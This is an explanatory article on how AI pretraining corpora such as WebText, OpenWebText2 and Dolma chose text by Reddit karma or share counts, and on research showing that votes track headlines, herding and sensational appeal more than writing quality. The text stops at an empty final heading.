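# Choosing AI training text by social-media score instead of writing quality

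## How social-media scores came to select training text

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots answer questions by repeating this prediction until they have produced whole sentences and paragraphs. In the first and largest stage of learning, called pretraining, the program runs through a huge body of text, called the corpus, predicting each next word and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely next time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a pretraining corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Building the base model took over 90 percent of the project's computing.

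One long-used way to choose training text is by engagement score, meaning any count of the reactions a text drew on social media, such as likes, shares, or upvotes minus downvotes. This takes almost no work because readers have already rated the text. But readers vote for many reasons, and writing quality is at best one of them. Writing quality here means how clear, accurate, well-structured and well-styled a careful reader would find the text.

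### The trouble with the raw web

Most of a modern corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of over 250 billion pages collected since 2007. Cleaning removes most of it. In *Dolma*, which documents an earlier open corpus from Ai2, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that their first pass over Common Crawl cut 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. For *Olmo 3*, the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, unusual length, stray symbols, internal repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number.

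These figures make the web look worse than it is. Much of what Soldaini and colleagues removed was not in English (61.7 percent of the data), and much of the rest was repeated headers and menus. Duplicates can also be good pages, and *Olmo 3* cites earlier evidence that pages with many copies tend to be better than average. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares five filtered versions of a Common Crawl sample with the unfiltered original and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. The sample held only about 670 million tokens, so the result may not apply to a corpus thousands of times larger, but it is a reason to qualify any claim that the raw web is unusable.

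In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels, and the team wanted something broader. They considered Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, but decided against it. Other researchers had found many of its documents "mostly unintelligible", and OpenAI's own first experiments ran into the same problem. Paying people to read and sort a full scrape of the web would have been "exceptionally expensive". The other researchers had kept only pages that resembled the test they wanted to pass, but Radford and colleagues did not use this method because they did not want to assume in advance what their model would be for.

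Reddit was useful for selecting training text because it had a large group of people who had already sorted the web for their own reasons. Its users post links and text in topic forums called subreddits, and other users vote each post up or down. The score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, is called karma. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, documentation from a later project, describes the attraction as "decentralized curation".

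### WebText

Radford and colleagues built OpenAI's new corpus, WebText, from every outbound link on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, a total of 45 million links. They fetched the pages and used two extraction programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to separate the text from the page code. For the version that trained GPT-2, they left out links created after December 2017. Then they removed duplicates and applied clean-up rules that they did not specify. According to OpenWebText2, these rules also removed non-English pages.

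OpenAI also removed all Wikipedia pages. Many datasets used to test language models draw on Wikipedia, and a model trained on the test material will appear more capable than it is. The explanation given with OpenWebText2 is instead that OpenAI already had Wikipedia as a separate dataset, but the paper's own account seems safer. The remaining text came to slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes, with fewer than one document for every five links and an average of about 5,000 characters per document.

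WebText used threshold selection, which keeps every text whose score reaches a fixed minimum. Its low minimum of 3 karma screened out links that nobody cared for, but an article with 3 karma was as eligible as one with 30,000. The corpus therefore contained texts that at least a few Reddit users had liked, not only the most popular ones.

Radford and colleagues called the score only a "heuristic indicator" of whether other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". None of these words refers to the quality of the writing, and two of them could describe a captioned picture. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), went further and credited the rule with "higher data quality" than Common Crawl offered.

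GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training aimed at them. Radford and colleagues trained all four of their models on WebText, so their scores cannot separate the effect of the karma rule from the effect of a large and varied corpus with cleanly extracted text. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *Lord of the Rings*, but could do poorly on highly technical or esoteric material. This is roughly what one would expect from training on text selected by Reddit users.

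### The open copies, and Dolma's vote rule

OpenAI released only a subset of WebText, in May 2019, and others rebuilt the dataset. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen produced the OpenWebTextCorpus (OpenWebText). Nobody outside OpenAI knew the clean-up rules, so they wrote their own. According to OpenWebText2, they broke each document into overlapping sequences of five items, used these to find near-copies, and dropped documents under 128 tokens. They ended with 8,013,769 documents and 40 gigabytes, which is very close to the size of the original, though the pages may not have been the same.

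The research group EleutherAI then extended the method with *OpenWebText2*, which covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and holds 17,103,059 documents, or 65.86 gigabytes. The minimum score remained 3, but OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication* places the karma filter after scraping instead of before it. The project planned to publish both the unfiltered and filtered pages with their Reddit data attached, which would let others try a different minimum score.

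The selection then spread to other models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled a corpus from 22 sources that anyone could train on. OpenWebText2 made up about 10 percent of it by weight. They included it twice in each full pass over the data, and their own Common Crawl extract once. Several open models, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, were trained on the Pile. The AI company Anthropic also trained its early research models partly on the Pile, and their 2021 data included OpenWebText.

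The score was first described as a sign that a link was interesting, educational or funny. Gao and colleagues later called it "a proxy for outgoing link quality", and EleutherAI shortened this to "a proxy for quality". No new evidence about votes supported these changes in wording. Soldaini and colleagues were more careful, warning that "quality filter" is a poor name for such tools because readers may take it to mean that a text is informative or comprehensive, when the filters apply criteria that are "inherently ideological".

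About 3 percent of the Dolma corpus is text that Reddit users wrote themselves, whereas WebText contained the outside pages they linked to. Soldaini and colleagues dropped every comment with fewer than 3 votes (upvotes minus downvotes), reasoning that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep inside a conversation and to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. They added that WebText and OpenWebText had used votes before them.

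Neither reason is about how well a comment is written. The best reply in a thread may be deep in it, where fewer people scroll down far enough to vote. The concern about heated exchanges is about tone. Elsewhere in the project, the team settled such choices by experiment. For instance, they chose a layout for Reddit threads by training small models on three formats and comparing the results. For the vote rule, they relied on earlier studies and precedent. Other filters also did much of the selection, since comments had to be at least 500 characters long and could not come from any of 26,123 banned or adult subreddits.

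### Four ways for a score to enter training

The simplest way to select text by score is to set a minimum, and this has been done with more than web pages. For the computer code in Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues filtered out projects with few or no stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they approve of. More recently, *GASTON* (2026), a research model of Reddit communities and their members, set a much higher minimum, keeping only posts with a score of at least 25, and described the cut as a "community-driven signal of quality". With any such threshold, the builder chooses the minimum score but not the size of the corpus, which depends on how much text meets it.

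In ranking selection, the builder sorts the texts by score and keeps only the top share. The builder decides in advance how much to keep rather than setting a minimum score, so whether a text is included depends on how the other texts scored. ELI5, a set of questions and answers drawn largely from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", includes the sorting step. The code published for it by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, discards answers under eight words and sorts the rest by score. The sorting removes no answers, but it makes it easy for later users to keep only the top one.

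Votes can also affect the selection of text indirectly, through a quality classifier, which is a small program trained to distinguish "good" text from ordinary web text. Highly voted answers can serve as its examples of "good" text. The classifier then scores billions of pages that no Reddit user ever voted on.

The remaining way is to turn the score into a reward, a number that later training pushes the model to increase. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from Anthropic, took a step in this direction with answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They gave an answer with $u$ upvotes the score

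$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big)$$

and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. Three upvotes make a score of 2, seven make 3, and a thousand make only 10, because each further point takes about twice as many votes as the one before. The asker's approval is therefore worth about as much as a doubling of the crowd's.

Askell and colleagues used these scores only to rank answers. For each question, they drew two answers with different scores and trained a "preference model" to rate the higher-scoring one above the other, using 5.8 million such pairs. Rounding the scores helps because answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both score 7, so they never form a pair. For Reddit, they skipped the formula and compared two comments at the same point in a discussion, treating the one with more upvotes as better. After further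 training on people's direct judgements, a preference model of this kind can supply the reward when developers train a chatbot.

### Who still selects by score

WebText has fallen out of use, and its method mostly has too, at least among developers who publish how they choose their data. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys current practice. Its tables of filters include website blocklists, limits on length and repetition, removal of duplicates, and programs that rate a page for educational value, style or toxicity, but not social-media votes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, does not filter by votes either. It filters by language, text quality, length, likelihood and toxicity.

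A major reason is probably that there are too few voted-on pages, however good, to fill a modern corpus. Fifteen years of Reddit links with at least 3 karma gave EleutherAI about 66 gigabytes. The cleaned web pool for *Olmo 3* holds 36.5 terabytes, more than 500 times as much.

Reddit was one of six sources in Ai2's Dolma dataset, but the *Olmo 3* pretraining mix, also from Ai2, has no Reddit source. The model's quality classifier still includes ELI5, a Reddit forum, among its examples of good text. In a shorter second stage of training, 5.9 percent of the tokens are multiple-choice questions that another AI model wrote from Reddit threads. The developers say they chose those threads by subreddit, favoring academic subjects.

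Large commercial developers have been less open about their training data. Soldaini and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude came with little or no information about their data, sometimes not even the size of the corpus. Meta's Llama 2 and models from Mistral and Qwen were free to download but came without the data or enough detail to reconstruct it. OpenAI had earlier published the karma rule, and Anthropic had published its upvote formula and a list of approved subreddits. The models covered by the 2024 findings have long since been replaced, and the findings don't show whether the same companies kept using votes, dropped them, or moved them into a classifier.

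## What a vote or a share measures

Users of a social-media site first see an article as a headline in a list and decide whether to click. The article's score depends on how many people saw the headline, how many of them voted, and what they knew about the article when they voted. Most of the research on this covers Reddit and Hacker News, a smaller, similar site for people interested in programming and technology. Most of it is about ten years old, as are the votes used to select WebText.

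### Who sees the article

A user who posts a link on Reddit posts it to one subreddit, where a formula combining votes and age sets its place in the list. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the version that Reddit used in 2014:

$$\text{hot score} = \log(u-d)-\frac{a}{750}$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the article's upvotes and downvotes, and $a$ is its age in minutes. With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase in net votes offsets 750 minutes (12.5 hours) of age. Going from 1 net vote to 10 therefore lifts an article as much as going from 10 to 100, so the first few voters have far more influence than later ones.

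Few people look far down a list of posts. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Interest dropped again after the 25th post, where the first page ended.

Stoddard measured how much an article's starting position affects its votes on Hacker News. He compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Because they had nearly the same votes and age, their starting positions depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those on the third.

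In 2013, Eric Gilbert found that about 52 percent of popular links on the picture forum r/pics had gone unnoticed the first time somebody posted them. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that these links can't have been dull, because they became hits on a later attempt. Olson also looked beyond r/pics and found that users ignored more than half of all posts. Gilbert's figure is for pictures, and the rate for articles may differ. His suggested explanations, which Nieman Lab reported, were the time of day, the poster's knowledge of the subreddits, and the wording of the title, all of which would apply to articles too.

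Reposting helps users find some of what they missed the first time, but it favours things already popular elsewhere. Stoddard followed 61,110 YouTube videos that users posted to r/videos in 2012. Users posted each video 1.5 times on average, but those with more than a million YouTube views 3.6 times, and they usually posted an obscure video only once.

### Voting on the headline

Glenski and colleagues studied what people do before they vote on Reddit. They recruited 309 registered users to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year from August 2015. Most participants mainly read headlines, and 84 percent of all participants opened something on fewer than half of the pages they loaded. About half voted in less than 1 percent of their recorded interactions, so scores come from an active minority.

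The participants voted on 41,540 posts. They voted on 30,421 of these, or 73 percent, without first opening the content or the comments. Nearly a third of the voters looked first less than 20 percent of the time, and about 17 percent looked first at least 80 percent of the time.

These figures probably overstate the problem for articles. Many Reddit posts are pictures or jokes that a reader can take in from the title and thumbnail. The extension also recorded only signed-in browsing on one browser, so it missed articles that people had already read on a phone or on the publisher's site. And the 309 participants were volunteers, not a random sample. But even if the true rate were half the measured one, more than a third of the posts would have received votes from people who had seen only the headline.

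A share may be no better than a vote as a measure of writing quality. Glenski and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people shared 59 percent of bitly links on Twitter without reading them.

The title alone can change a post's score considerably. In 2013, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared repeated postings of the same image on Reddit, which let them separate the appeal of the picture from the appeal of its title. According to Stoddard, they found that the title's wording played a large role in popularity. This is a problem for anyone building a corpus, because people may have voted for the title rather than the text the model trains on.

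### How early votes attract later ones

Reddit displays an article's score next to it, so later voters can see how earlier voters rated it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how seeing other people's choices affects which music people choose. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the other participants to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

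All eight worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and the same sort of listeners, but a song's share of downloads varied more between them than between groups of people choosing independently. Quality alone therefore did not determine success. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest than when people chose independently. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. By that standard, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

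Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity ranking for 12,207 new participants. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they report that for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

According to Stoddard, a 2012 reanalysis of the original data by Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts changed which songs people tried but not how likely they were to download a song after hearing it. People still judged the songs mostly for themselves once they had listened. Reddit voters who don't open the article have less chance to correct the crowd with their own judgement.

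Herding can also change judgement. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site they could not name. MIT News reports that the site resembled Reddit and that the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments started with an upvote, some with a downvote, and some with neither. Readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

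A planted upvote on a comment made positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by 25 percent (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). A planted downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed it and others corrected it. The site listed comments by date, so an extra upvote could not move a comment to a better position. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least a significant part of the effect.

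On Reddit, votes change a post's place. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program that picked the newest post on the site every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. It randomly gave each of 93,019 posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Not counting the planted vote, upvoted posts finished with scores 11 percent higher on average than untouched posts and were 24.6 percent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Downvoted posts finished with scores about 5 percent lower.

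The result for comments was different. One upvote did not significantly raise their average score, but one downvote lowered it by 37 percent, perhaps because the downvote pushed some comments out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default.

An 11% effect is large for a single vote but small compared with the differences in score between posts. Most posts in the experiment ended with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands. Herding on this scale therefore adds noise to a score but doesn't make it worthless.

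### The case for the score

Stoddard wanted to know how badly all this distorts the rankings on real sites, and found less distortion than he expected. He defined an article's quality as the relative score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of users, without displaying any votes. Nobody can observe that score directly, so he estimated it from the way votes came in. Every ten minutes over two weeks in 2014, he recorded the votes and position of articles on Hacker News and in five large subreddits. He then fitted this model:

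$$v_{it} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\exp(p_{it} + q_i + \beta_1\,\text{age}_{it} + \beta_2 \log S_{it})\big)$$

The Poisson distribution is a standard way to describe how many events happen in a fixed period. Here, $v_{it}$ is the number of votes that article $i$ receives in one ten-minute interval. In the model, this number depends on the visibility of the article's current place ($p_{it}$), the article's appeal ($q_i$), its age and its current score ($S_{it}$). Each article moves through several places and each place holds many articles, so the regression can separate $p$ from $q$.

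Stoddard tested the method on the song data by fitting it to the eight worlds with visible download counts and predicting downloads in a ninth, where the songs appeared in random order without counts. According to the extended abstract of his work, the predictions were about 10 percent too low but explained 80 percent of the variation.

Stoddard then measured the rank correlation between estimated quality and actual scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 for Hacker News, 0.75 for r/todayilearned, 0.63 for both r/videos and r/pics, 0.59 for r/news and 0.54 for r/worldnews. For the song experiment, it was 0.57. Few mediocre articles became top hits, and few of the best ended with low scores. In the version titled *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, Stoddard calls popularity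 "a relatively strong reflection of intrinsic quality".

This is good evidence that luck does not dominate the score. It is much weaker evidence about writing, because "quality" here means the ability to attract votes under fair conditions. A misleading headline that many people upvote would count as high quality. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because the quality estimates and the final scores come from the same votes, so a lucky burst would raise both.

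Stoddard also had to leave out the articles that users ignored. Users posted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the two weeks, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. He reconciles his results with Gilbert's by describing a "two-stage process" in which many articles disappear early regardless of quality, but the score is a good guide to relative quality among those that get a reasonable amount of attention.

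A low minimum score like WebText's acts at the first stage, where articles either get attention or don't, so it probably discards many good articles by accident. That loss is acceptable while there are plenty of others. Ranking the articles that did get attention gives a more reliable measure of voters' preferences, so those preferences matter more when a builder selects text this way.

### What voters reward in the writing

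*Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) tested how well a program could predict which of ten comments, written one after another in the same Reddit discussion, would end up with the most karma. Using only the timing and structure of the discussion, the program was right 22 to 31 percent of the time across six subreddits, compared with 15 to 19 percent for guessing. Adding features of the text and its author improved this by about 2 to 5 percentage points in four subreddits but made the predictions slightly worse in r/AskMen and r/worldnews. The most widely useful features were signs of informative content and relevance to the discussion.

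Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, had more success at prediction, using 582,000 comments from 11 subreddits. Their best predictors were measures of emotional tone and subjectivity. A model that combined these with timing identified the top comment in 67 percent of cases in r/worldnews, 41 percent in r/askscience and 25 percent in r/AskReddit. Their timing-only model is a poor baseline, though, because it never picked the top comment in any subreddit, which is worse than guessing.

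In all 11 subreddits, comments more relevant to the post scored higher. Most other features, including strong emotion, raised scores in some subreddits and lowered them in others. Users of r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/science favoured objective comments.

Voters also like writing in their community's usual style. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) modelled the style of eight subreddits from common words and grammatical patterns. In all eight, discussions closer to the subreddit's usual style tended to get more karma, with correlations from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics. Discussions closer to its usual topics did not, and in several subreddits they tended to get less.

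Some of this overlaps with writing quality, since a careful reader would also prefer an informative, relevant comment to an empty one. Matching the local style and mood is a different skill. None of these studies checked whether the comments were accurate or well argued, and the readability formulas that Horne and colleagues included measure clarity only crudely.

*Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017), an experiment on large public Facebook Pages, comes closer to testing reactions against quality. The researchers chose at random whether to sort comments by date or by feedback from other users. When comments were sorted by feedback, readers saw better comments and wrote better replies. This result favours the score, but newest-first order is a weak baseline, and on Twitter popularity is only weakly linked to judged quality. None of the Reddit studies compared karma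 with experienced editors' grades of articles, so they don't show how strongly karma is correlated with good writing.

### Bought and coordinated votes

Some votes carry no information about the article. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote brigading", in which a large group agrees to vote a post up or down, and "vote nudging", in which the poster asks a few friends for early upvotes. Posters can also downvote competing posts to improve their own position. Glenski and Weninger consider nudging the easiest and most common form of manipulation, but say it is hard to know how often it happens. Sites can easily catch several votes from the same internet address and can detect most large campaigns. A few friends at different addresses, or a few paid accounts, are harder to spot.

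A low minimum score is easy to reach by manipulating votes. A Reddit post starts with its author's own vote, so two more accounts would be enough to bring a link to WebText's 3 karma, provided nobody voted it down. Getting into the top few percent takes many more votes, but early votes help there too, as the experiment with planted upvotes showed. People who manipulated votes before 2017 were presumably trying to reach Reddit's readers, not influence language models. A developer who announced a vote rule today would give people another reason to manipulate votes.

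### What strict selection does to a corpus

Voters can reward several things at once, so selecting by score changes several traits of a corpus at once. The size of each change follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the score and some trait of the text, such as writing quality, both follow the normal bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from their average, and call the correlation between them $r$. A text with score $s$ then has an expected trait value of $rs$. If a builder keeps only the top share $p$ of texts, and $z$ is the score at the cut-off, the average score of the texts that remain is

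$$\frac{1}{p}\int_z^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The average of the trait therefore rises by

$$\Delta = r\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

For the top 10 percent, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)/p$ is 1.755. Real scores are far from normally distributed, since most posts get almost no votes and a few get thousands. But selection depends only on the order of the texts, so we can rescale the scores to fit a normal curve, except for the many tied scores at the bottom.

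The table assumes that score has a correlation of 0.3 with writing quality and 0.5 with sensational appeal, meaning the power to provoke more emotion or curiosity than the substance warrants. These correlations are illustrative and do not come from any study. The second is higher because many people seem to vote based on the headline.

| Texts kept | $\varphi(z)/p$ | Gain in writing quality ($r=0.3$) | Gain in sensational appeal ($r=0.5$) |
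|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

On these assumptions, stricter selection improves the writing but increases sensationalism more. The gap between the two gains is 0.16 standard deviations for the top half of texts by score and 0.35 for the top tenth. In an unselected corpus, about 2.3 percent of texts lie more than two standard deviations above average on any one trait. In the top half, about 3.5 percent would be that well written and 4.2 percent that sensational. In the top tenth, the shares would be about 6 and 10 percent.

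Luck in who sees an article equally weakens the score's correlations with good writing and with sensationalism. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, the gains in both from selecting by score shrink by about 30 percent. Correcting for exposure would therefore select more strongly for sensational text as well as for good writing.

Builders of training sets have used both low and high minimum scores. Most of the posts that Glenski and Weninger sampled scored 2 or less, so a minimum of 3 karma keeps somewhat less than half. Stoddard found that the top 10 percent of r/videos posts in 2012 began at a score of 23, just below the minimum of 25 that GASTON's builders later chose. The same minimum can be stricter in a quiet subreddit than in a busy one. If voters respond more to sensational appeal than to good writing, a builder can limit the distortion by keeping the minimum low and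 using something other than votes to choose among the texts that pass it.

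## Why sensational articles rise, and how much reached the training data

Clicks, shares and votes reward somewhat different writing. Few researchers have measured sensationalism itself, and most instead count emotional words or ask readers what a text made them feel. A sober report of a massacre would score highly on either measure, so these studies capture only part of what makes content sensational.

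### Clicks

The best evidence concerns clicks, because a publisher can show different headlines to different visitors and count the results. Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, did this for thousands of stories. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

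Upworthy chose at random who saw which headline for the same story, so the wording must have caused the difference. The effect is small, though. One more negative word would raise the share of viewers who clicked on an average headline from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent. Other differences between headlines mattered more. In one experiment on a story about marijuana, a headline teasing readers who knew what "4 and 20" meant drew clicks from 0.94 percent of viewers, while a plainer one drew clicks from 0.58 percent. Both headlines led to the same article, so clicks have the same weakness as votes cast on a headline alone.

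Titles alone predict popularity fairly well. Stokowiec, Trzciński and colleagues (2017), in *Shallow reading with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to predict from the title whether a news item would be more popular than the median. It was right 67 percent of the time for 4,090 Facebook videos, measured by views, and about 75 percent of the time for 38,182 articles, measured by comments. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One of the titles it rated highest, about a teenager hit by a car while playing Pokémon Go, belonged to a video with 20.8 million views, while a roundup of the day's biggest stories had 48,000. Titles reveal the subject as well as the style, so these results don't isolate the effect of clickbait wording.

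### Shares

Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What makes online content viral?*, studied the nearly 7,000 articles the New York Times published over three months and recorded which ones reached its list of most e-mailed articles. They controlled for where and how long each article appeared on the website. Positive articles did better than negative ones, but how strongly an article stirred its readers also mattered. Awe, anger and anxiety helped an article reach the list, while sadness made it less likely to. In Scientific American's *The Secret to Online Success*, they ranked awe ahead of anger and anger ahead of sadness. Much of what inspires awe, such as a good article about astronomy, isn't sensational.

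In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. Each such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. The model multiplies these effects, so three of the words would mean about 73 percent more. But in the same-sex marriage debate, where most tweets were celebrating, tweets with positive moral-emotional words spread further and tweets with negative ones spread less. For two of the three topics, the effect of moral-emotional words was weaker in tweets that contained a link, which are the most relevant to choosing web articles.

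In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021), Burton, Cruz and Hahn tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. Without controls for factors such as follower count, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. They then tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. This count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five it predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words alone. In data this large and noisy, a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence that people share a tweet because of its moral language.

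Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a new replication and a meta-analysis of 27 studies, covering 4.8 million messages. On average, each word was associated with 12 percent more sharing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 19 percent. This is good evidence that the correlation is real, though smaller than first reported. It does not settle whether the words cause the extra sharing, because combining observational studies cannot replace an experiment.

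News outlets' posts show a similar pattern. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined about 600,000 Facebook posts and 227,000 tweets from liberal and conservative media. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 10 to 17 percent more shares, and each positive word with 2 to 11 percent fewer. Each negative word was associated with 5 to 8 percent more shares, except on conservative outlets' Facebook pages, where it was associated with about 2 percent fewer.

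These studies measured the wording of posts, but the tone of the linked article matters more for building a corpus. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) measured that tone for 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. Users posted links to negative articles 91 percent more often than links to other articles, after adjustment for various article characteristics. The difference was 98 percent on Facebook and 34 percent on Twitter. It held for politics, local news, global news and family topics, but not consistently for sport.

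A decade earlier, Berger and Milkman had found the opposite for articles that readers of one newspaper e-mailed. Both results may be right, because people may e-mail a friend different articles than they post publicly. Watson and colleagues also cite Dutch research in which positivity predicted shares better than negativity. In *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, joyful tweets about research on the virus got 25.6 percent more retweets than unemotional ones. Strong emotion increases sharing more reliably than negativity does.

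False stories also seem to have an advantage. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet the false ones. Fact-checking organisations had investigated all of these stories, but most ordinary reporting is never fact-checked, so the figure compares false rumours with true rumours, not with typical newspaper articles.

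Clicks and shares disagree about several emotions:

| Feature | Clicks on Upworthy headlines (Robertson and colleagues) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Slightly more | Fewer (Berger and Milkman; Brady and colleagues) |
| Fear or anxiety | Slightly fewer | More e-mails (Berger and Milkman) |
| Anger | No clear effect | More e-mails (Berger and Milkman); depends on the topic on Twitter (Brady and colleagues) |
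| Moral language | Fewer | More, if the words are also emotional (Brady, Rathje and colleagues) |

Robertson and colleagues suggest this is because people click in private but share in public, and sharing also shows others which group they belong to and what they care about. If so, a corpus chosen by shares would contain more moral outrage than one chosen by clicks, even if both came from the same pool of articles.

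### Established sources and popular ones

An article's publisher may matter more than its tone. In *The Pulse of News in Social Media*, Bandari, Asur and Huberman (2012) counted the tweets linking to about 42,000 news articles from one week in August 2011. They compared these counts with a rating of news sites based on how often and how prominently Google News featured them. Among the 90 top-rated sites in their data, the correlation between a site's rating and its tweets per article was close to zero (−0.05). The Christian Science Monitor averaged 16 tweets per article, with several articles getting none, while the technology site Mashable averaged nearly 1,000, with a minimum of 360.

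The other leaders included Google's own blog, an unofficial blog about Facebook and several marketing blogs. These are not obviously sensational. They were aimed at the people who used Twitter most in 2011, and some of their writers were experts at promoting their own work. Bandari and colleagues also tested for subjective language, using a program trained on partisan talk shows as examples of subjective language and on congressional broadcasts and an academic journal as examples of objective language. Subjectivity hardly helped to predict how many tweets an article would get. The measure was crude and covered only titles and short summaries, but the result counts against the idea that a heated style is the main reason articles become popular.

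The difference between the two publishers also shows why the tweet cutoff matters. About 6 percent of the tweeted articles in a sample of 10,000 got more than 100 tweets. A builder who kept only those would have taken every Mashable article in the data and probably very few from the Monitor. A minimum of 3 tweets would have let in many articles from both.

### What users say they want

Readers who react to a post may not want to see more like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed and the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what the person would react to. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being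 told which list each came from.

The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06) but its political choices lower (−0.18). Comparing tweets from the same person's feed rules out the explanation that people just follow angry accounts.

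Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking readers what they want would therefore remove some outrage from a corpus but might make it more one-sided. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they chose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already selected.

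The same mechanism affects share counts. If a site shows provocative articles to more people because its algorithm predicts they will draw reactions, those articles collect more shares. Someone who later uses the counts to build a corpus cannot easily tell how much of the sharing reflects readers' preferences and how much reflects the extra exposure.

### Votes on Reddit

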